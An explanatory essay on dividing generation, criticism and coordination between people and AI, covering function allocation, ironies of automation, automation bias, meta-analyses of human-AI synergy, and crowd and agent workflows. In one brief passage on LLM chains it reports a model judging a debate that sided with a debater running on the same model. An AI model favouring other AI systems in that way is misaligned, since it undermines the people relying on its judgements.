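# How to divide generating, judging and coordinating between people and AI systems

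## How work is divided between people and machines

A human-in-the-loop system needs a contribution from a person to finish its task. The size of that contribution varies widely. A translator may rewrite most of what a program produces, while a bank clerk may only press a button to release a payment that software has prepared. The designers of each system decide which parts of the work go to the person and which to the machine, a decision engineers call function allocation. Engineers have argued about it since the early 1950s, at first over air traffic control and later over power stations, cockpits and chemical plants. The question now also arises in writing, programming and research because of language models, which are programs that produce text in response to written requests.

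### Generator, critic and coordinator

A generator produces content, such as an idea, a plan, a draft, a piece of code or a proof. A critic judges existing content by finding faults, scoring it, choosing between versions or approving it. A coordinator sets the goal, splits the work, assigns the parts and decides when to stop.

A town council might need a two-page report on whether the public library should open on Sundays. The coordinator sets the question and the length, splits the work into visitor numbers, staff costs and a recommendation, assigns each part, and eventually declares the report finished. The generators write the parts. The critic notices that the cost section leaves out heating, picks the second of two opening paragraphs, and approves the final text. A critic who only picks the better opening paragraph is a selector.

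Each of these jobs could go to a person or to a language model, so a human in the loop can have very different work to do. The librarian could write the report and ask the model for objections, or the model could write it and the librarian could approve it. Software could also split the report into paragraphs and send each to a different freelancer, so that people generate and a program coordinates.

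Some acts belong to more than one role. An outline of the library report is content, because someone thinks it up and others can criticize it, but it also directs everyone who writes from it. Whoever writes the outline often decides more about the report than whoever writes the sentences. Instructions can also combine roles. "The cost section is too long" is a judgement, while "Cut the cost section to 200 words" implies the same judgement and adds a direction. A critic who instead crosses out the surplus sentences and rewrites the rest is expressing the judgement as content. So a person who types only short instructions to a model may be doing most of the criticism and all of the coordination, even though the machine writes every word of the report.

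### Fitts's list

The best-known early approach divides work between people and machines by ability. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air navigation and traffic control, and one chapter listed eleven ways in which either people or the machines of the day performed better.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
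| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Read literally, the list means that engineers should automate everything in the right-hand column and leave the rest to people. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) cites a 1997 review which found that practitioners still used the list or its variants more than any other method.

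The Fitts list's obvious weakness is that it compares people with the machines of 1951. Fitts and his co-authors wrote that they could not foresee what machines people would later build, and that nobody had yet built one that could reason inductively, drawing general rules from particular cases. Machine learning now does this. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) put the list's eleven statements to 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries. The answers favoured machines on detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which Fitts had given to people. The survey measured opinion, not performance, but even judgement, the last ability on the list's human side, looks less secure now that people ask language models to judge their drafts.

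Updating the list would not satisfy its sharper critics, whose arguments de Winter and Dodou recount. Jordan argued in 1963 that a machine can replace a person to the extent that the two are comparable, so a method based on comparing them will always tend to design people out. Fitts himself had written in 1962 that if engineers cannot build a machine to perform some human function, this only shows how little psychologists understand the function, and he called his own list-making "trivial and somewhat misleading". In 2002, Dekker and Woods disputed the assumption that a machine can take over one function without changing the person's remaining work. In their view, each new machine changes what people are good and bad at, often in ways its designers did not expect. They advised designers to stop asking who does what and to focus on making machines work well with people.

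De Winter and Dodou reply that an engineer cannot use this advice to decide whether to automate a given function, and that the list describes well what engineers do automate, which is mostly routine work. Their reply seems right but incomplete. A designer has to compare person and machine for each function, using current evidence, but that comparison leaves out how the resulting division of work affects the person.

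### Licklider's division, and automation by degrees

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a division that looks more like what many users of language models now adopt. People would coordinate, set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and evaluate the results. Computers would do the routine work between those decisions, generating material by turning a hypothesis into a model, running it against data and plotting the graph.

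The evidence for the proposal came from a record that Licklider, a psychologist by training, kept of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. To compare six sets of measurements of how well listeners understand speech in noise, for example, he spent several hours converting the figures to a common form and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He also found, to his embarrassment, that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. He observed only himself, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate.

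Licklider did not expect the division to last. He conceded that machines would probably come to outdo the human brain in most of its functions, guessed that the interim might last "10 or 500" years, and gave people the job of setting goals "at least in the early years". He also gave people the job of handling very improbable situations for which the computer had no routine, and this duty turned out to be the troublesome one.

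Fitts and Licklider mostly assign each function to either people or machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) treats automation as a matter of degree, set separately for four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At higher levels, the machine suggests an option and waits for approval, and at the highest it acts without asking. In the library example, software could collect the visitor counts and compute the averages unaided, make a recommendation that the librarian may reject, and leave the librarian to send the report.

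This improves on two columns because "the machine proposes, the person decides" is now one of many possible settings. But the stages overlap in written work. A model that drafts the recommendation has already chosen which figures to mention, so a librarian who only makes the decision relies on evidence the model selected.

The label "human-in-the-loop" can obscure how much a system decides on its own. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, use it only for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and calls on a person when a case is risky or uncertain. They use "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which the person decides and the AI only advises, a distinction they take from Natarajan and colleagues. They add that designers should judge an advisory system by the quality of the decisions people make with it, whereas they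 usually judge an AI-driven system by the machine's accuracy.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what happens to people as machines do more of the work. It is about industrial plants where a control system runs the process and a human operator stands by, and it also uses examples from flight decks.

She argues that a designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not think how to automate. The designer does not choose these remaining tasks because they suit a person. The operator has to monitor whether the automatic system is working and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it is not.

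People need skill to take over a process from a machine, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent long enough only watching may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they acquire this knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a worry that the plants of her day relied on operators who had once run the process by hand, and that the next generation would never have done so.

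An operator who must take over during a fault also has no chance to prepare. Operators who ran a plant manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. During a fault the process is behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual, despite having had less practice.

Bainbridge thought it was humanly impossible to monitor machines in the way designers wanted. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

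Even an attentive operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the computer has the job precisely because it decides faster and takes more into account than the operator does. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is hard to see why anyone should rely on the operator's judgement of its decisions.

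Operators therefore get less practice as the automation improves, and the systems that need a person least often may need the most investment in training. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. She argued that where a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if this makes it somewhat less efficient. These measures all reduce the savings from automation. She also cited an experiment by Ephrath in which computer assistance made the results worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

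Some of these points predate her paper. De Winter and Dodou point out that the 1951 Fitts report had already urged caution about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over from them, and had warned that pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose their skill.

It is less clear how much of Bainbridge's argument applies to office work. Much of it depends on time pressure, and she concluded that people working without it can be impressive problem solvers. A librarian checking a draft, for example, has time to read it twice. But the loss of practice does not depend on time pressure, and neither does people's difficulty in checking work they could not have done themselves. The blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies the argument to AI agents, programs that do office work while a person is meant to monitor them. Researchers would need to measure whether these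 people lose skill, rather than infer it from chemical plants.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Bainbridge's operator fails to notice that something is wrong, but a person can also see contrary evidence and still accept the machine's suggestion. This tendency is called automation bias. Suppose a model's draft gives a neighbouring library's Sunday visitor count as 4,200, while a printed count on the librarian's desk gives 2,400. A librarian who reads both and leaves 4,200 in the report simply because the model supplied it shows automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain the bias in terms of attention. They find it in people handling several tasks at once, in experts as well as beginners, and conclude that simple practice or training does not remove it.

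This makes a record of approvals hard to interpret. If people repeatedly approve similar actions, the system may be able to take those actions safely without asking, as Cheng and Cheng suggest, or the approvers may have stopped checking. Planting errors would distinguish these cases, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators then stop trusting it.

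Anchoring means staying close to the first draft or answer one has seen. A colleague's draft can have this effect, but because a machine can produce a full draft in seconds, the first version anyone sees is likely to be the machine's. The librarian may correct every wrong figure and still keep the draft's order of topics and its lukewarm recommendation, when starting from a blank page would have produced a quite different report. Fact-checking does not prevent this, because a draft can anchor its reader without containing any errors. Someone who writes down a recommendation before opening the draft at least has a second starting point.

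### Augmentation and synergy

A person and a machine working together show augmentation if they do better than the person would alone, and synergy if they do better than either would alone. The two differ only when the machine is better than the person, because the pair can then outperform the person without outperforming the machine.

Suppose the librarian has to judge whether each of 100 catalogue entries contains an error. Working alone, the librarian is right about 70 entries and the model is right about 85. Together they are right about 80. This is augmentation, because they do better together than the librarian does alone, but it is not synergy, because the library would have done better to let the model work alone. If they had been right about 90 together, it would have been both.

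Suppose the librarian looks at the model's verdict on every entry and may overrule it. The model is wrong about 15 entries, and the librarian corrects 6 of those. It is right about the other 85, but the librarian wrongly overrules 11 of them. The joint score is 85 + 6 − 11 = 80, five points below the model's score alone. Synergy would require more good corrections than bad ones, so it depends heavily on whether the librarian can tell which of the model's answers to doubt. A librarian who accepted every verdict would score 85 but add nothing to the model's work.

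## What 106 experiments found about people and AI combined

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, they showed augmentation without synergy, meaning that people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners alone. The invented librarian, who scored 80 with the help of a model that scores 85 alone, also fell short of the better partner.

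### Which experiments counted

Vaccaro and her co-authors searched three databases for papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. A paper qualified if it described an original experiment and gave numerical scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to work out how much the scores varied. The search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Many of their 106 experiments had several conditions or measures of performance, so there were 370 comparisons, or effect sizes, in total.

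Requiring all three scores is unusual. Many studies report only how people do with and without the AI. Without a score for the AI alone, these studies can show augmentation but not synergy. The requirement also excludes any task that a person or an AI cannot do alone.

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and the quality of a text, so their results were all converted to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores spread around the average. It also includes a small correction for small samples. If librarians working alone find 70 errors on average, librarians with a model find 75, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative g means that the combination did worse than what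 it was compared with.

### The pooled results

The 95 per cent interval in the last column gives the range of averages that the data leave plausible.

| Combination compared with | Effect sizes | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | 370 | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
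| The better of the two, creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

As the second row shows, the combinations did no worse than the AI alone on average, and may have done somewhat better, because the AI was weaker than the people in about a third of the comparisons. The combinations did worse on average only when compared with whichever was better in each experiment, the people or the AI. An organisation that has never tested its staff and its software separately doesn't know which is better, so it could not simply have switched to that one.

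In a decision task, participants chose from a set of options or gave a number. In a creation task, they produced something open-ended, such as a summary or an image. The average for creation tasks was significantly higher than for decision tasks (p = 0.006). It was also positive, but its interval includes zero, so these experiments do not establish that people and AI achieve synergy when they create things. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, went further and claimed that on many creative tasks the combinations were often better than the best of either working independently. Only 34 of the 370 effect sizes, about a tenth, came from creation tasks, which is weak support for that claim.

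The results also varied widely around the averages. Of the 315 decision results scored by accuracy, the combination beat both the person alone and the AI alone in 140, or 44 per cent. The augmentation figure may be too high, because statistical tests suggested that studies in which the AI helped people were more likely to be published. The same tests found no sign of this bias for synergy.

### When a person's corrections help

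The librarian's 6 good corrections and 11 bad ones are one case of a general rule. Suppose an AI answers correctly with probability p, and the person corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share w of its right ones. The right answers that survive make up p(1 − w) of the total, and the corrected ones add (1 − p)c, so

joint accuracy = p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

Subtracting p, the accuracy of the AI alone, leaves a change of (1 − p)c − pw. The pair therefore beats the AI only if

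(1 − p)c > pw

or, rearranged, if c/w is greater than p/(1 − p). The person has to be more likely to overrule a wrong answer than a right one, and the required ratio equals the number of right answers the AI gives for each wrong one.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts gains and losses the same way for methods that replace the majority answer. It subtracts the number of right answers a method makes wrong from the number of wrong answers it corrects, then divides by the number of cases. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change the result, so c should count only the errors that the person corrects.

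If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time and a person corrects half of its errors, the two together are more accurate than the AI alone only if the person wrongly changes fewer than about 5.6 per cent of its right answers. At 5 per cent, joint accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, slightly better than the AI alone. At 10 per cent, it is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, which is four percentage points worse.

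An AI that is right 99 per cent of the time leaves its reviewer almost no room for mistakes. It gives 10 wrong answers in every 1,000. A person who corrects half of them gains five right answers, so to improve on the AI alone they must wrongly change fewer than five of the 990 it got right, or about one in 200. Someone who still wrongly changes 5 per cent would lower joint accuracy to about 94.6 per cent. Even a perfect reviewer could add only one percentage point.

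The same reviewer can therefore help a weak AI and harm a strong one. A person who corrects half of the errors and spoils a tenth of the right answers would raise an AI's accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent, but would lower the 90 per cent AI to 86. This reviewer starts to do harm once the AI's accuracy passes about 83 per cent. If the AI improves while the reviewer's habits stay the same, the combination will lose any synergy it had. In practice the habits probably change too. People may object less often to a system that is rarely wrong, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

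In an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and people with the AI scored 69, so their interventions lowered the AI's accuracy by four points. On the birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and people with the AI scored 90. The AI got 27 of every 100 bird pictures wrong, and people must have corrected at least 17 of those to produce a net gain of 17. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling which of the AI's answers to doubt. That fits these two results well, since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks. But the AI's accuracy probably also matters in the pooled data, because a higher p makes the inequality harder to satisfy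 whatever the person's skill.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026) later asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right in 75 per cent of trials. To do better than such an AI, a person must be more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Someone who corrects half of its errors must therefore spoil fewer than one in six of its right answers.

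In a study by Mishra and her co-authors, showing people how the AI reached its answer did not make them better at choosing when to override it. Some participants saw the separate verdicts that the AI had drawn from the car's photographs and from its specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, people followed the advice more often, although the researchers had arranged the trials so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the verdicts disagreed, people's decisions did not change. The display reduced overriding in general, which lowers both w and c. This may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found, across 370 effect sizes, that neither explanations nor a statement of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

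### Objections to the averages

More than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis gave advice to a person who then made the final decision. The person nearly always judged the AI's answers, so the averages are of little use for predicting results when people generate the content or coordinate the work. The averages also come from laboratory tasks that researchers chose, which may not resemble the way organisations use AI.

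Only three of the experiments, with four effect sizes between them, gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to support any conclusion. The individual results are more informative. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and told the AI which features mattered, and the AI then made the assessment, the reverse of the usual order. Together they reached 93 per cent accuracy, against 75 for the therapists alone and 87 for the AI alone. Hemmer and colleagues also found synergy, using software that selected which images to pass to a person.

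Lai and colleagues had an AI write a summary of an online post and a person edit it. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries that people wrote from scratch and 4.7 for the AI's unedited ones. Editing improved the AI's drafts, but people did better without them. Anchoring on the AI's draft could explain this, though the scores alone can't confirm it. Dividing the work evidently doesn't guarantee synergy, and who goes first may matter a good deal.

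An anonymous referee, whose comments are in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, objected to the use of average performance in an early version of the paper. The referee argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear rare, serious errors, and that a system can be better on average while making more of them. The inequality can account for this. If an error that the person would have caught does K times as much harm as a right answer that the person spoils, the person is worth having when K(1 − p)c > pw. With the 99 per cent AI, and a reviewer who corrects half of its errors and spoils 5 per cent of its right answers, K has to be at least about 10. K easily exceeds that when the errors are missed tumours and a spoiled answer means an unnecessary second scan, but is unlikely to for catalogue entries. The published paper accepts much of this argument, and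 recommends measures that include how likely different errors are and how much harm they do.

The age of the experiments is a more obvious problem. The search ended in mid-2023, so nearly all of the AI systems predate the language models now in use. In 65 of the 370 comparisons, the researchers simulated the AI's output instead of using a working system. Average synergy was −0.56 in the papers from 2020, −0.47 in those from 2021 and 0.01 in those from 2022. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the human supervision of AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect. From those figures alone, a reader in 2024 could reasonably have expected newer systems to produce synergy.

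### Later evidence on generative AI

They have not done so on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the old collection. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61) compared with people alone, and −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) compared with the better of the two partners. The second interval overlaps heavily with the one for the 2024 figure of −0.23, so the lower score is not good evidence of a decline. It is also based on only 171 effect sizes, because most studies still don't test the AI working alone.

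The new analysis found more synergy in experiments where the person and the AI divided the work (p = 0.031). The 2024 paper had too few such cases to test this. The new analysis also found that people gained more when the AI explained its answers, where the 2024 paper had found no effect. Both results are exploratory because the analysis compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

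*AutoAnalysis* is unusual because AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, and an auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions on whether to include a paper. Some errors must remain, but they would have to be large and mostly in one direction to turn the estimate of −0.35 positive. Without the eight most unusual of the 54 experiments that tested synergy, the estimate is still negative, at −0.20. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it too reflects the models of a year or two ago more than the latest ones.

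*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 21 results on creative work from 2,798 participants. People with generative AI produced more creative ideas than people without it (g = 0.27, 0.02 to 0.53). This is augmentation again, but the comparison leaves out what the AI would have produced alone, so it can't settle whether the promising 2024 figure for creation tasks was real.

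Medicine has the most direct comparisons, but *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies that qualified, and its estimates are very imprecise. Across two studies, clinicians with a language model scored about five percentage points higher on combined measures of diagnosis and treatment, but the reviewers calculate that the effect in a new setting could range from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested the model alone, the combination did not always beat it.

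Individual trials have found similar results. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians and an AI assess cases independently, and the AI then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, but the difference between its score and those of the assisted groups was not statistically significant.

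The gap was wider in a trial on kidney disease, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. Clinicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2 per cent of cases unaided and 57.5 per cent with AI suggestions, while GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 per cent. The clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's. They fell short of GPT-5 because they failed to adopt correct suggestions, which counts as spoiling in the inequality just as much as overruling them does. If the suggestions they saw were as accurate as GPT-5 working alone, they must have passed over at least a quarter of the correct ones.

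Outside medicine, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check debt cases in which the defendant never responded. The assistant cited passages from the case documents to support its conclusions. Reviewers became 5.3 percentage points more accurate and checked most of the legal requirements 24 to 34 per cent faster. The citations may be the reason, because reviewers could look up the passages to tell wrong answers from right ones, and the used-car buyers had no way to do that.

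Another way to avoid bad overrides is to combine people's and models' answers by calculation, so that nobody decides whether to override the machine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* describes a method that does this with separate diagnoses from physicians and language models. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. The physicians generate diagnoses but don't have to judge the models' diagnoses, so their knowledge contributes even when they would have judged poorly.

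## Soylent and Human Tool: software assigns the work to people

Software can coordinate work by deciding who does what, whereas the method that pools diagnoses from physicians and language models uses software only to combine the answers. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes an early system that assigned work, an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent editing jobs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for a few cents each. A writer could select a passage and press a button to have it shortened or proofread, or could type a request in plain English, such as changing a story to the present tense.

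### Lazy Turkers and Eager Beavers

While developing Soylent, its designers ran 2,256 tasks with 8,809 workers. Roughly 30 per cent of the results of open-ended tasks were poor, and the designers described two kinds of worker who produced them.

The "Lazy Turker" does as little as possible to get paid. One worker, asked to proofread a school essay full of mistakes, added a single letter to correct the spelling of "comradeship". This was the only word a web browser would have underlined, according to a revised version of the paper, which Kittur (2015) introduced. The "Eager Beaver" does too much. Asked to reword a phrase in the same essay, one worker put ten adjectives in a row where the sentence needed one, making it ungrammatical. Bernstein and his co-authors thought both types wanted to show clearly that they had done the work, and that vague instructions left them to choose how.

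Other workers introduced new mistakes. In the essay, which was about *Of Mice and Men*, some shortened the title to *Of Mice* or called the novel a film. If the next worker had built on their edits, the mistakes would have accumulated.

### One paragraph through Find-Fix-Verify

Soylent's designers split each job into three steps and gave each step to a separate group of workers, a method they called Find-Fix-Verify. The revised paper illustrates it with a paragraph that begins "Soylent is a prototype crowdsourced word processing interface. It focuses on three main tasks".

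In the Find step, ten workers read the paragraph and each marks at least one part that could be shorter. The software keeps any passage that at least two of them (20 per cent) marked. Suppose two workers mark the join between the opening sentences.

In the Fix step, the software highlights this passage for five more workers. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only the sentences that contain the passage, so an Eager Beaver can do little damage. One worker merges the sentences into "Soylent, a prototype crowdsourced word processing interface, focuses on three tasks". Another writes "Soylent is a prototypes", which is ungrammatical. The workers also vote on whether the passage could be cut entirely.

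In the Verify step, five new workers see the rewrites in random order, with the changes highlighted. Each worker has to pick at least one rewrite with serious errors of style or grammar and at least one that changes the meaning, and the software discards any rewrite that a majority rejects. The writer then moves a slider to choose a length, and the software searches for the combination of remaining rewrites that best fits that length.

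The Find and Verify workers are critics, and the Fix workers are generators. The software coordinates all of them, and the writer judges the finished text.

Having one person both find and fix a problem would be cheaper, but a Lazy Turker would always choose the easiest problem. Separating the steps lets the software direct that worker to a passage they would otherwise ignore. It also shows which rewrites address the same problem, which would be hard to work out if everyone had edited the whole paragraph.

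Soylent bars Fix workers from the Verify step so that they cannot vote for their own rewrites. A single vote matters because the groups are small. If only three people vote, two rejections remove a rewrite, so if its author were one of the three and voted to keep it, both of the others would have to reject it. Even authors voting in good faith might miss their own errors, since people who had noticed an error would probably not have submitted the rewrite.

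### Costs, delays and errors

Bernstein and colleagues tested the shortening feature on five texts. They paid 8 cents for each Find task, 5 cents for each Fix and 4 cents for each Verify.

| Text | Final length | Cost | Workers | Minutes per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post, 3 paragraphs | 83% | $4.57 | 158 | 46–57 |
| Published research paper, 7 paragraphs | 87% | $7.45 | 264 | 49–84 |
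| Draft research paper, 5 paragraphs | 90% | $7.47 | 284 | 52–72 |
| Rambling email, 6 paragraphs | 78% | $9.72 | 362 | 44–52 |
| Highly technical text, 3 paragraphs | 82% | $4.84 | 188 | 132–489 |

Processing a paragraph cost $1.41 on average. Most of the delay came from waiting for people to accept the tasks. Across the three steps, the median wait totaled 18.5 minutes and the median working time just under two minutes. Whole paragraphs took longer because each step needed several workers and could stall if too few accepted the task. Kittur reported in 2015 that researchers had since cut recruitment time from minutes to seconds, for instance by paying workers to stay on call.

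The workers suggested 126 ways to shorten passages, and 37 of these (29 per cent) were ungrammatical. The Verify voters rejected 19 of the 37, along with 15 good suggestions. Of the 92 suggestions left, 18 (about 20 per cent) were ungrammatical. The voters made 33 wrong decisions, only four fewer than if every suggestion had been accepted, which would hardly justify paying for the vote if all errors were equally harmful. But rejecting a good rewrite usually does little harm, because the writer still has the original wording, whereas accepting a bad one damages the document.

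The proofreading feature did better. In five texts with 49 errors, it caught 33, Word's own checker caught 15, and together they caught 40. Soylent fixed 29 of the 33 it caught, although 28 of the 62 corrections workers proposed were ungrammatical. Bernstein and his co-authors concluded that workers are much better at verifying than at writing. The shortening results support this less well, perhaps because the voters were asked a different question. Proofreading voters chose the best correction, so they needed only one good candidate, while shortening voters had to decide which rewrites were unacceptable.

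### From crowds to chains of model calls

A language-model chain splits a task into several model calls and feeds the output of one call into the next. In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on crowd workflows and 39 on chains, and found that both use the same kinds of step. They also rebuilt three crowd workflows with gpt-3.5-turbo: Soylent's shortening feature, a system that sorts items into categories, and one that writes short stories.

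The model needed more supervision than the crowd in some ways. It sometimes proposed shortening phrases that were not in the text, or altered quotations, so the researchers added ordinary code to check for both. It also did better when they requested editing, merging and deleting separately. Five people usually produce five different rewrites without prompting, but the researchers had to word each parallel request differently to get enough variety from one model.

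The rule that fixers must not verify is harder to transfer to models. Some of the studies that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reviewed found that a model improves its work by checking it, while others found that it tends to agree with its earlier answers even when they are wrong. In one study, a model judging a debate was more likely to side with a debater that ran on the same model. A second call to the same model is therefore a poor substitute for a second person, and a call to a different model may work better.

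Chains also take many steps, as crowd workflows do. The rebuilt sorting workflow never left out an item, whereas 84 per cent of the category trees the model made from a single prompt left out at least one. But the workflow took about 44 minutes and 18,900 calls on average, compared with 24 seconds and one call for the single prompt. Newer models might make fewer mistakes from a single prompt, which would make the extra steps harder to justify.

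### Human Tool: the agent calls on a person

Soylent's designers fixed the steps in advance, and the software only carried them out. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, February 2026) gave the planning itself to an AI agent. Agents often work by calling other programs, such as a search engine or a flight database, and the Model Context Protocol is a standard for describing those programs to an agent. *Human Tool* describes a person to the agent in a similar way. The revised Soylent paper had warned against treating people as "a new kind of abstracted API call", meaning a request from one program to another. *Human Tool* maintains that "tool" refers only to how the agent coordinates the work and does not reduce the person's authority.

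Before using the system, each person answers eight multiple-choice questions, which produce a profile in three parts:

- Capabilities covers judgement, creativity, practical skills and the ability to find things out in the outside world.
- Information covers expert knowledge, private knowledge and personal preferences.
- Authority covers which decisions the person wants to make and what data they will share.

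In the paper's example, a traveller called Alice has occasional creative ideas and is often unsure of her preferences. She leaves most decisions to the AI but makes the major ones herself.

The agent divides the goal into tasks and subtasks and assigns each step to itself or to the person. It has to involve the person if a step needs any of eight things: a decision, a new idea, an action in the outside world, professional knowledge, private information, a personal preference, someone to take responsibility, or permission. It keeps a list of what is finished, under way or waiting for the person. Its instructions also cover how to ask, including when to probe, hint, disagree or use emoji. At the end it asks the person to confirm the result.

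*A2H (2026)*, a proposal from the same month, describes people in less detail. Its "Human Card" lists a person's identity, role, areas of expertise, contact channels and current availability. An agent that needs a code review can search the cards for an available person with the right label. The card records authority only as a label, such as "legal_approver", and doesn't include which decisions the person wants to keep.

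### What the Human Tool experiment compared

Tang and colleagues tested Human Tool with 32 people aged 21 to 35, after excluding one other because of system errors. Half planned trips within a budget and other constraints, and half wrote story outlines. Each person did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with Human Tool and one with an ordinary assistant that had the same model (GPT-4o), interface and travel or writing tools. With the ordinary assistant, the person had to divide up the task and decide what to ask for.

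Travel plans scored 86.7 per cent for accuracy with Human Tool and 72.7 per cent with the ordinary assistant. A language model gave story outlines an average score of 68.4 with Human Tool and 58.6 with the assistant. Twenty independent human raters preferred the Human Tool outlines in 61 per cent of comparisons and the others in 37 per cent. Story writers reported about 20 per cent less mental effort with Human Tool. Travel planners also reported less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

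These gains are large, but who coordinates was probably not the only thing that changed. Human Tool also had a profile of the user, a method for breaking down tasks and detailed instructions on how to ask questions. Participants credited the clear, step-by-step structure. An ordinary assistant that suggested a plan and then let the person run it might have done as well, but the experiment did not test one. The paper also reports only significant results, so it is hard to tell how many other measures showed no difference.

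The paper starts from a finding by Vaccaro and her co-authors that people working with an AI tend to do worse than the AI alone when it is better at the task than they are. Tang and her co-authors suggest that this happens partly because people are left coordinating work that the AI could coordinate better. Their experiment can't test that explanation, because they didn't measure how well GPT-4o did alone. Human Tool may have produced better plans than the usual arrangement but worse ones than GPT-4o would have produced by itself.

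### People who had to coordinate

*A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations (2026)*, also from February, recommends the opposite arrangement, in which a person calls on several agents through the same protocol. A central principle is keeping people in charge of the overall workflow.

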